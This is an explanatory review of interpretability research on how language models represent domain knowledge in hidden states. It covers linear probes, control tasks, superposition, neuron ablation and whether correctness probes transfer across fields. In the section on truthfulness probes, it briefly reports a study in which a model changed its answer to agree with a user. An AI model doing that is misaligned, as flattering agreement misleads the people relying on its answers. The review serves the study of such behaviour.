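# How specialised domain knowledge is organised in the hidden representations of neural networks

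## What hidden states are, and what it means for knowledge to be distinct or localised

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It uses one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answer questions about drug classes, contract law and integrals. The usual design does not reserve one part of the network for medicine and another for law, but training may still produce such a division. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the inner workings of trained networks, investigate whether it does. They mostly examine hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each piece of text on the way from input to output. If medical questions produce a recognisable pattern in the hidden states at some point in the network, those states contain some information about medicine. It is harder to say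 what else the pattern shows, partly because papers use "distinct" and "localised" in different senses when they describe a field's knowledge.

### One question, from tokens to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In the common decoder-only type, each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a question that will serve as an example: which compound is a vasoconstrictor (a drug that narrows blood vessels), (A) ergotamine or (B) araldite? The correct letter is A.

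The model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Drug names break up in different ways, so the first or last fragment may not identify the drug. That is one reason why Khwaja and colleagues asked for a letter and not for a name. The model then looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in their study, has 32. Each layer changes a token's vector by addition:

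new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector a transformer holds for one token after a given layer. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so the hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all layers up to that point. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself.

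Attention moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, reads part of their hidden states, and adds the weighted mix to the current token's hidden state. The question about ergotamine ends with "Answer:", and the hidden state at that colon can contain information about the compounds only if attention moves it there.

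The feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then applies a non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one entry in the longer list.

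After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the ergotamine question, we only need to compare the scores of the letters A and B.

Researchers do not fully agree on how a fact gets into that final vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early feed-forward blocks added many attributes of Beats Music to the representation of the subject's last token. Information about the relation, ownership, then reached the final token, and attention heads in the upper layers extracted the matching attribute, Apple. This account does not fully apply to other model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues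 (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early feed-forward blocks also contributed to recall in GPT and Llama models, but that early attention contributed more in models based on Qwen.

### Recognising a field, holding its facts, reasoning with them

To test where the answer comes from, Khwaja and colleagues replace "vasoconstrictor" with "bronchoconstrictor" in the question, which changes the correct answer from A to B. Both versions are medical, so a classifier that sorts text by field should give them the same label. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the hidden states contain the fact that decides between A and B. Many studies of "domain knowledge" use only this kind of classifier, so they measure recognition of the field.

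Some model behaviour falls between recognising a name and knowing a fact about it. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) joined invented stems to real drug endings to make names such as "dimicillin", and found that models often treated the result as a real drug of the class that the ending implies. Since dimicillin doesn't exist, the models had no facts about it and inferred its class from the ending alone. They may do the same for some real drugs.

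Holding a fact is also different from using it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example, in which GPT-3 correctly stated the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic but then gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. Current models do not make this error, but the distinction remains, and a study can find the rule inside a network without finding whatever applies it.

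### What researchers count as a domain

Experimenters define domains by grouping texts or questions, most often by academic subject, such as law or chemistry. Other studies group by language and treat English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code as separate domains. Fewer studies group by kind of reasoning. For example, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) contrasts prompts framed as reasoning tasks with prompts framed as factual recall.

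A finding about languages gives little reason to expect the same of subjects. Spanish and Chinese differ in almost every token. But Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *Decodable but Not Detachable* that a question about cellular respiration and one about differential equations are both in English, with similar syntax and an overlapping academic vocabulary.

How finely domains are divided also matters. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) separates broad domains such as medical text from "micro-domains" such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Armstrong and colleagues pool anatomy, biology, chemistry and clinical knowledge into one biomedical category, and they concede that finer partitions might reveal structure that theirs misses.

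For academic subjects, the labels come largely from MMLU, a test by Hendrycks and colleagues. It contains 15,908 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional medicine, with at least 100 test questions per subject. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. Because the questions share one format and are already sorted by subject, researchers can use them to compare fields. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, sorts its questions into 14 disciplines. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) use these disciplines to compare results across fields in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*.

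Nobody designed the labels for studying hidden states, and they have defects for this purpose. High-school psychology and professional psychology count as two subjects, so a difference between labels can be a difference in difficulty. Some questions test recall and others test problem solving. The standard prompt also opens by naming the subject, so a classifier working on hidden states from that prompt may detect only the subject's name. When the prompt included the answer options, Armstrong and colleagues found in a pilot experiment that hidden states at the final token clustered by the letter the model was about to give, so they went on to use only the question text.

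### Three claims inside "distinct"

The weakest claim is that a domain is decodable. To test this, a researcher freezes the model, collects hidden states, and trains a probe (a small classifier or regression) to predict the domain of each one. The domain is decodable if the probe is more accurate than both chance and a suitable control, such as a classifier trained only on which words the question contains.

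A stronger, geometric claim is that the hidden states of one domain occupy a region of their own, or vary along directions that other domains don't use. The strongest claim is that a component is causally selective, meaning that removing it harms performance on one domain much more than on the others. Researchers test this by removing the component, usually by setting its activation to zero. Armstrong and colleagues arrange such results in a damage matrix, with a row for each domain whose neurons they switch off and a column for each domain they then test. They subtract from every entry the damage done by switching off the same number of random neurons. Selective components produce large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere.

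A probe can perfectly decode which field a question belongs to even when no neuron serves only one field. As an invented example, suppose a block has two neurons. Medical questions set them to (5, 4), legal questions set them to (4, 5), and the model answers correctly in either field only if the two values add up to more than 8. A probe that subtracts the second value from the first gets +1 for medicine and −1 for law, so it separates the fields perfectly. Switching off the first neuron reduces the sum to 4 for medicine and 5 for law, while switching off the second reduces it to 5 and 4, so the model fails in both fields whichever neuron is removed.

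For the same two neurons, how similar the two fields look depends on whether their common average is subtracted first. The cosine of the angle between (5, 4) and (4, 5) is 40/41, or about 0.98, so the fields seem to point in almost the same direction. Subtracting their average, (4.5, 4.5), leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which point in exactly opposite directions. A report that two fields overlap or separate therefore means little unless we know whether the average was subtracted.

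Real models can behave like the invented one. Armstrong and colleagues define a neuron's domain share as its average activation on one domain divided by the total over all domains. In the example, the larger share is 5/9, or 56 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they could decode four groups of subjects with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but none of 939,008 neurons had a share above 60 per cent for any group.

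### What "localised" can mean

Saying where a network holds knowledge requires choosing a unit of analysis. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, describes the options, from coarse to fine.

| Unit | What makes it convenient | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A whole layer | There are few, so slow methods remain feasible | A layer carries many features at once |
| A component, such as a feed-forward block or an attention head | Easy to list; heads show how information moves between tokens | Heads usually serve several functions, and others may compensate when one is missing |
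| A neuron or a set of neurons | Researchers can test single neurons one by one | Most respond to unrelated inputs; n neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets |
| A direction or subspace | Can capture what many neurons carry jointly | Finding it usually takes an extra tool, such as a trained classifier |

The survey uses "neuron" for any coordinate of any activation vector, including the hidden state. The narrower sense restricts the term to coordinates inside the feed-forward block, because the non-linear function there acts on each coordinate separately. This gives those coordinates a special status and gives training some incentive to align features with them. A single coordinate of a hidden state need not mean anything, because one could rotate the residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with identical behaviour but entirely different coordinates.

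Whether a result counts as localised or dispersed can therefore depend on the unit of analysis. In the two-neuron example, the probe found a single direction for the field, but that direction was spread equally across both neurons.

### Features as directions

Work on directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) did much to popularise. The hypothesis is that a network represents features of its input as directions in the space of activations. A feature is, loosely, a property such as "this passage mentions an antibiotic", though the paper discusses three definitions and doesn't firmly adopt any of them. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and is present with strength x₁, and so on, the hidden state is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … Features represented this way are easy for the network to use, because each block begins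 by multiplying its input by a matrix, and a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if that feature is a direction.

Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, the representations of the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak version still stands, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. A causal version requires that adding a concept's direction to a hidden state changes that concept in the model's output, which a successful probe alone does not show.

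Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a small transformer that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent, so the first probes had missed information that was present under a different description. Their survey also covers work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, which found linear representations for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Much specialist knowledge involves pairings that are rare in text, so a linear probe's failure to find it is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

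### Superposition, worked through

A model has far more to represent than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021 that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the residual stream has to carry the output of about a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Storing more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions, is called superposition.

The simplest interesting case has three features in a plane, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart: W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for each feature is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the hidden state is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two values of −0.5 are interference, a trace of feature 1 in the readings for absent features. A ReLU sets both to zero, leaving the correct values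 of 1, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore store three features without error when only one is present at a time.

The readings become inaccurate when features occur together. With features 1 and 2 both present, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features are detected but at half strength. With all three present, the vectors cancel and the hidden state is zero, the same as for an empty input. This matters less when features are rare. If each feature independently appears in 1 per cent of inputs, about 1 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, compared with 57 per cent if each appears in half of all inputs.

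Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data of this kind and found that training produced such arrangements, including triangles, once the features were rare enough. They also varied which features occurred together. Given two dimensions and two pairs of features, networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that always occurred together, so that neither disturbed the other, and opposite directions for features that never occurred together. In a larger trial with two sets of ten co-occurring features and only ten dimensions, each set got ten nearly perpendicular directions, and the two sets overlapped.

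If the two bundles are medicine and law, the theory makes a prediction about domains. Terms for drugs, doses and symptoms appear in the same passages, so their representations need to avoid interfering with one another. A drug class and a doctrine of contract law rarely appear together, so they can share neurons with little interference. Switching off a shared neuron would then damage both fields, but a probe that weighs thousands of neurons together could still easily tell medical text from legal text. Information about a field can therefore be clearly present even if no neurons are dedicated to it. This makes single neurons a poor guide to how a field is represented, which is a large part of the motive for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to recover the overlapping directions individually.

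The prediction rests on small networks and synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues themselves call it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Spanish and Chinese seldom appear in the same passage, so the co-occurrence argument implies that they should readily share neurons, yet Armstrong and colleagues found nearly separate sets of neurons for the two. They attribute this to training text that already divides by language at the level of tokens. The theory allows for this result, because a feature in the toy networks could get its own dimension if it was important or frequent enough, and the language of a passage affects the prediction of almost every word in it. Features that rarely co-occur can share neurons with little interference, but researchers have to measure whether a given model shares neurons between two fields.

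## Reading the subject of a text from hidden states with classifiers

The simplest way to test whether hidden states distinguish between fields is to train a probe to predict a text's field from them. Such probes take little compute to train and usually score well, but the scores are hard to explain because medical questions differ from legal ones in wording, length and layout as well as in the knowledge they require.

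### How a linear probe works

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used linear probes with unusually thorough controls. They trained the probes to predict three yes-or-no properties of a user's request: whether it needs information from outside the model, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. The procedure would be the same for subject labels such as medicine and law.

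They fed each request to the model and, before it generated any text, took the hidden state at the prompt's last token from every layer. Only that position can draw on the whole prompt. (Some researchers average over all tokens instead, as Armstrong and colleagues did with their exam questions.) They rescaled each coordinate to mean zero and unit variance, using only the training examples, and fitted a separate logistic regression at each layer.

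With several domains, logistic regression gives each domain k a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ. For a hidden state h, the score of domain k is

sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

and the probability that the probe assigns to that domain is

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all domains j)

If medicine, law and mathematics get scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct domain. In this example, −log p is 0.41 if the question is medical and 2.41 if it is mathematical. The usual objective, given in full in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), also penalises large weights.

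Accuracy on the training examples means very little. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates and Choo and colleagues had 1,600 training requests, so a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of them, even a random one. They therefore used 160 other requests to choose the best layer for each property and tested the probes on a further 920. The test requests included 400 from five topic areas reserved for testing and 200 from benchmarks not used in training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes read from layers 7, 14 and 16 of 32 and got all three properties right for 94 per cent of the test requests.

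### What a high score can hide

A word list is enough to tell that a question mentioning ergotamine is probably medical. *ScoutRoute* (2026) describes a system that sends each question to one of several specialised models. The system identifies the question's domain from word statistics, without using hidden states. It applies logistic regression to TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give less weight to those that are common across texts. If a probe on hidden states does no better than such a classifier, its success may come entirely from vocabulary.

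A probe can also predict a text's subject from its format rather than its content. If all the legal questions come from one dataset and all the medical ones from another, the probe can succeed by recognising each dataset's template. Length can be a similar clue, because a clinical case history may be ten sentences long and an algebra problem only one.

Another worry is that a probe learns the task by itself and relies little on the structure of the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, a language model that predates current transformers. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could get the labels right only by recognising each word and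 memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. Adding a hidden layer raised the part-of-speech score only to 97.3 per cent, but the larger probe could memorise many more of the random labels and scored 92.8 per cent on the control task, which reduced selectivity to 4.5.

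The control also changed which layer looked better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have been more accurate because word identity was easier to read from it.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that a control task gives "love" one fixed label, although in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Pure memorisation is the best way to solve such a task, so the task resembles language very little. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe, contrary to Hewitt and Liang's reasoning. Researchers still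 use control tasks. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies them to the features of sparse autoencoders, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the answer to probes that are too powerful.

Random labels are a less useful control when a probe predicts the subject of a whole question. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random label in training and apply it in the test, but few questions do. A probe trained on shuffled subject labels will therefore score near chance on new questions, whatever information the probe trained on the true labels uses. Beating this control shows only that the hidden states contain something related to the label, which could be vocabulary.

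*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both always predicting the most common class and a classifier trained on the prompt text. The study's text classifiers use word statistics, and some also use surface features such as question length and the number of digits and capitalised words.

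How well probes appear to perform depends on the control they are compared with, as a medical study by Tayebi Arasteh (2026), *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, shows. It tested 22 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on 20,611 clinical claims, each with one of four grades for the strength of the evidence behind it. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so 50 per cent is chance. Probes reached a median of 71.8 per cent, against 44.8 with shuffled labels. But a TF-IDF classifier reached 78.9, and adding hidden states to it improved the result for none of the 22 models. The probes beat a classifier based on claim length, hedging and word frequency by 11 points, so they picked up more than those surface features, but most of what they picked up seems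 to have been the choice of words.

Choo and colleagues got a better result from the same kind of comparison. Their probes scored 93 to 95 per cent across four models, compared with 86 for the best classifier that saw only the text. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables and asks how many cables it lists, which sounds like a query to a live inventory although the request contains the answer. On these requests, the Llama probes fell from 94 to 60 per cent, and the best text classifier scored 39. The probes therefore used more than the cues available to the text classifiers, but a good part of their success still depended on wording.

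A comparison between a probe and a word-count classifier is harder to interpret for academic subjects, because specialised vocabulary is part of what makes a text medical or legal. If the classifier matches the probe, the probe gives no evidence that the model represents medicine as more than a set of words, though the model may still do so. Armstrong and colleagues report no word-count comparison for their subject probes, so the accuracy of those probes doesn't show whether the model represents more than vocabulary.

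Another check is to train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. Tayebi Arasteh used claims graded under three separate schemes. Probes trained on two schemes and tested on the third scored 52.0, slightly below the shuffled control's 53.1. Scores on held-out clinical topics ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The perfect score is an artefact. Some topics coincided with a single source and its grades, so the probe could succeed by detecting the source. Testing on a new dataset is a good check only if the label is no longer tied to features that happened to occur with it in the training data.

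### Four fields in four small models

In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of academic fields in four decoder-only models: Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They compared these with DeBERTa, an encoder, in which each token can draw on the text before and after it.

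They picked 30 of MMLU's 57 subjects at random and grouped them into four domains: mathematics (1,064 questions), law (1,763), humanities (2,003) and biomedicine, including chemistry (2,528). They put formal logic in the humanities. A second pool came from datasets with other formats: GSM8K (school-level arithmetic word problems), MedMCQA (medical exam questions), CaseHOLD (identifying what a cited court case decided) and articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They ran 5,000 samples from each pool through the models and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer.

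For each layer, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the hidden state's coordinates and plotted these against depth, calling the resulting curve a trace. In the decoder-only models, the standard-deviation traces grouped by field, and samples from the second pool followed the same pattern. DeBERTa showed no clear grouping. In a further test with twelve datasets and varied prompt templates, Phi-3-mini's traces shifted with the prompt up to about layer 16, especially in law, then stayed stable. Versions of the models that other developers had fine-tuned (trained further on specialised data) kept largely the same separation.

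Hipolito Garcia and colleagues conclude that hidden states capture basic characteristics of a domain and not superficial features of the text. The traces are too crude a measure to support that. A trace reduces thousands of coordinates to one number per layer. The medical and legal vectors in the two-neuron example, (5, 4) and (4, 5), both have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their traces are identical even though a probe can tell them apart. Together, the two numbers fix the length of the vector:

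squared length = number of coordinates × (mean² + standard deviation²)

These statistics contain almost no information about the hidden state's direction. The separated curves therefore show that the last token's hidden state tends to have a larger norm for some fields than for others. This pattern is real, but a prompt's final token, template or length could also produce it, and the study includes no word-count or length baseline for the traces. The mean is also a weak measure because rotating the coordinates would change it without changing what the model does. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues left the means out of their main comparison because these values were less stable across models.

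The same limit applies to their most suggestive observation, that the traces for mathematics and biomedicine lay close together, especially in Gemma-2B. They attribute this to the structured, logical reasoning both fields require. But two fields can have hidden states of equal length that point in different directions, so overlapping traces are not evidence of shared knowledge or reasoning. In Llama 2 7B, the traces of all fields except law fell within similar ranges. They also warn that a trace may mix several subdomains and may not generalise to other datasets with the same label.

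The practical test was model selection, using a classifier on the raw hidden states. The classifier, a three-layer network, was trained on 4,000 MMLU questions to identify the domain. Each domain had an assigned model: a version of Phi-3-mini fine-tuned on mathematics, another fine-tuned on medicine, and the original for law and humanities. The baseline always used the assigned model. The alternatives included a DeBERTa classifier trained on the text and a semantic router, which compares a question's embedding (here a single vector for the whole text) with those of 1,000 sample questions per domain.

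| How the model is chosen | GSM8K | MATH | Mean of the other four tests | Mean of all six | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned model for the field | 0.400 | 0.057 | 0.414 | 0.352 | – |
| Classifier on Phi-3-mini's hidden states | 0.560 | 0.144 | 0.417 | 0.395 | +12.3% |
| DeBERTa trained on the text | 0.395 | 0.060 | 0.411 | 0.350 | −0.7% |
| Semantic router | 0.374 | 0.064 | 0.410 | 0.347 | −1.6% |
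| Classifier on DeBERTa's hidden states | 0.183 | 0.086 | 0.402 | 0.313 | −11.2% |

(For the semantic router the paper prints an average of 0.336 and a loss of 9.2 per cent, which do not match its six scores.)

The gain of 12.3 per cent is relative and amounts to 4.3 points of accuracy. About 95 per cent of it comes from two mathematics tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH. This is surprising for a gain from recognising domains, because a classifier that labelled every mathematics question correctly would send them all to the mathematics model and score exactly the same as the baseline. To gain 16 points on GSM8K, the classifier must have sent at least 16 per cent of the questions to a model assigned to another field. Its misclassifications raised the score because the mathematics model was the weaker one on those questions. DeBERTa almost matched the baseline on GSM8K, so it may well have identified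 domains more accurately, but the comparison reports only task accuracy.

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues suggest that the specialist had overfitted to its training data and that hidden states can match a question to a model better than a domain label can. If they are right, hidden states would be useful for choosing a model, but this would be little evidence of how they represent mathematics as a field. Later work also uses hidden states for model selection. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) uses the last token's hidden state at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and finds that simple classifiers can compete with more complex routers. *ScoutRoute* uses hidden states to estimate whether a model will answer correctly, and word counts to identify the domain.

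### Limiting a probe to a few neurons

An ordinary probe may use every coordinate, so its success doesn't show whether the information is spread over thousands of neurons or held in one. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* with k-sparse probes, linear classifiers that may give non-zero weight to at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does nearly as well as one with k = 256, a single neuron carries most of the information a linear classifier can use.

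Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer with 8,192 neurons contains about 3 × 10¹⁷ sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. They then trained a probe, discarded the neurons with the smallest weights and repeated this with ever smaller sets. For small sets, they could also use an algorithm that provably finds the best one. They applied the method to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

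Their clearest results were for what they call context neurons, which respond to the kind of text a token appears in. They found one for French, one for the programming language Go and one for US patent documents. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the Go neuron, in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model, was active on it only in Go code.

They tested these neurons by ablation, setting a neuron's activation to zero and measuring the change in the model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token. Loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed in others. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average. In the largest, with about 524,000, the rise was only 0.2 per cent. Larger models presumably have other neurons that do similar work, though ablating one neuron cannot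 confirm this.

Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about saying that such a neuron represents exactly one thing. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons were inactive in code comments. A neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity and section headings for the rest. The score was high because the test data contained too few headings to lower it.

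Results for intermediate values of k are also ambiguous. If one neuron identifies athletes poorly and several identify them well, the feature may be in superposition, or the model may have separate neurons for different sports that together cover all athletes.

These contexts are also not academic fields. Patent text comes closest to a professional domain, but patents follow a rigid form, so a neuron for them could be responding to legal boilerplate rather than to anything about engineering or patent law.

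Later work has confirmed that such neurons exist but suggests that any single one matters less than it first appeared. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found many language-specific neurons throughout the model. Some separated Arabic from other languages perfectly, but none controlled the output language by itself. Armstrong and colleagues also found neurons selective for languages and code, but none as selective for academic subjects.

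*How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) suggests that dedicated neurons are also exceptions within their layer. It sorts neurons by how much each belongs to a topic, a language, and an abstract pattern, such as the tipping point, that can occur in many fields. In a middle layer, few neurons belonged mainly to one of the three, and most contributed to many patterns, topics and languages. The sharing followed associations in ordinary text. When the researchers pushed texts about tipping points away from their original topics, the texts moved to physics, the field in which the pattern usually appears. A neuron that helps to signal physics may therefore partly represent a pattern that is common in writing about physics.

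### Decoding and use

If a probe beats a text-only classifier and still works on new datasets, a linear function can extract the domain from the hidden states, but later layers may not compute such a function. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that probes test whether information is represented "independent of whether the model uses this information for prediction". A model must keep a lot of information about its input to continue the text, and some of what a probe finds may be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer.

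Choo and colleagues also asked the models to classify the requests in words. Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right 68 per cent of the time, against 94 per cent for the probes. This gap could mean that the model fails to use what its hidden states contain, but it could also arise because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled examples while the prompt gave the model four. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information in their hidden states when they choose a tool.

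Finding out whether a model uses a direction in its hidden states requires changing those states and observing the result. Tayebi Arasteh added the direction associated with stronger evidence to the hidden states of six models while they generated text. If the models used that direction to determine how certain a claim is, the certainty expressed in their text should have changed more than when a random direction of the same size was added. It did in only three of the six models, and the average difference was not statistically significant.

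## Whether a signal of correctness learned in one field works in another

A probe that recognises medical text may be detecting only vocabulary. Probes trained to separate right from wrong answers come closer to measuring knowledge, because the same medical question can be answered rightly or wrongly. Several groups have trained such probes on one field and tested them on another to see whether models represent correctness the same way in, say, law and biology. Scores usually fall, sometimes to chance, but most of these tests changed the type of task along with the subject, so the change of subject may not be the only cause.

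### How a transfer test works

Researchers collect hidden states for right and wrong answers in one field, find a direction that separates them, and then use it to score answers from a second field. Most studies report AUROC, where 50 is chance. If a direction scores 80 in its own field and 50 in the other, researchers usually infer that the model represents correctness differently in the two fields.

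A probe trained to recognise correct answers in one field can fail in another even when the two fields share a signal of correctness. Suppose that right answers differ from wrong ones by (1, 2) in medicine and by (1, −2) in law. The medical direction scores the legal difference at 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so it ranks wrong legal answers above right ones. Yet the average of the two differences, (1, 0), separates right from wrong in both fields. The probe trained only on medicine fails in law because it mixes this shared signal with a stronger one that reverses there.

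Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found something similar in Llama 3.3 70B. They used true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one type worked on the others, but almost completely failed to detect when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere. When they removed the shared directions from the hidden states, they still found directions that worked for one domain and stayed near chance on the rest. General and domain-specific signals can therefore coexist, though the domains in this study are types of truth, not academic subjects.

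*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the same pattern for question sets. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, scored between 39 and 66 on three other sets, depending on the model. Probes trained on each of those sets did find a signal, and training on several sets together raised Qwen2-7B's transfer scores by about 30 points on two of them.

When a probe fails to transfer, researchers often cite a low cosine between the two probes' directions as supporting evidence. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine explained only 56 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, while a version weighted by how much the hidden states vary in each direction explained 98 per cent. The weighted version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of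 −0.8. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.83, because the weights differ only on the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first.

A probe can also fail to transfer for more mundane reasons. The two fields may use different question formats, and the probe may depend on a feature of multiple-choice options that free-form answers lack. Error rates may differ too. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, accuracy was 62, 33 and 20 per cent in three categories of question, so a probe could predict errors fairly well by recognising the category. This would not help on a test without those categories. A direction estimated from too few examples is also noisy, which lowers both its transfer score and its cosine similarity with any other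 direction.

Sometimes a probe trained on one task works on another, but not the reverse. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict the outcome of a model's check on its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, scored 93 on trivia questions, but the trivia probe scored only 59 on MNLI. The two tasks must still share some signal, because the MNLI probe worked on trivia.

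### Directions built from fifty questions

In work separate from their study of subject neurons, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction of correctness in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of fifty questions, they ran the model on the question followed by the correct answer, then on the question followed by each wrong answer. They took the last token's hidden state h from a layer 56 to 70 per cent of the way through the model and scaled it to length one. The contrast for question i is

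dᵢ = h(question i, correct answer) − average of h(question i, wrong answer)

The direction is the average of the fifty contrasts, again scaled to length one. To answer a new question, they take the dot product of this direction with the hidden state for each option and choose the option with the highest product. Subtracting the wrong answers is essential. When they instead subtracted the hidden state for the question with no answer, the direction mostly reflected whether an answer was present. In all three models under 3 billion parameters, using it to choose options was less accurate than using the model's own probabilities.

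Armstrong and colleagues compared correctness directions from three tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA, and MMLU high-school biology, which they call "domain knowledge". In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine between any two of these directions was below 0.16 in absolute value. Gemma-2-2B reached 0.25 between ARC and biology and 0.30 between ARC and TruthfulQA. Of the larger models, Qwen-2.5-7B had a cosine of 0.311 between ARC and biology, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed at or below 0.10 for every pair. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that models represent different kinds of correctness in nearly independent subspaces.

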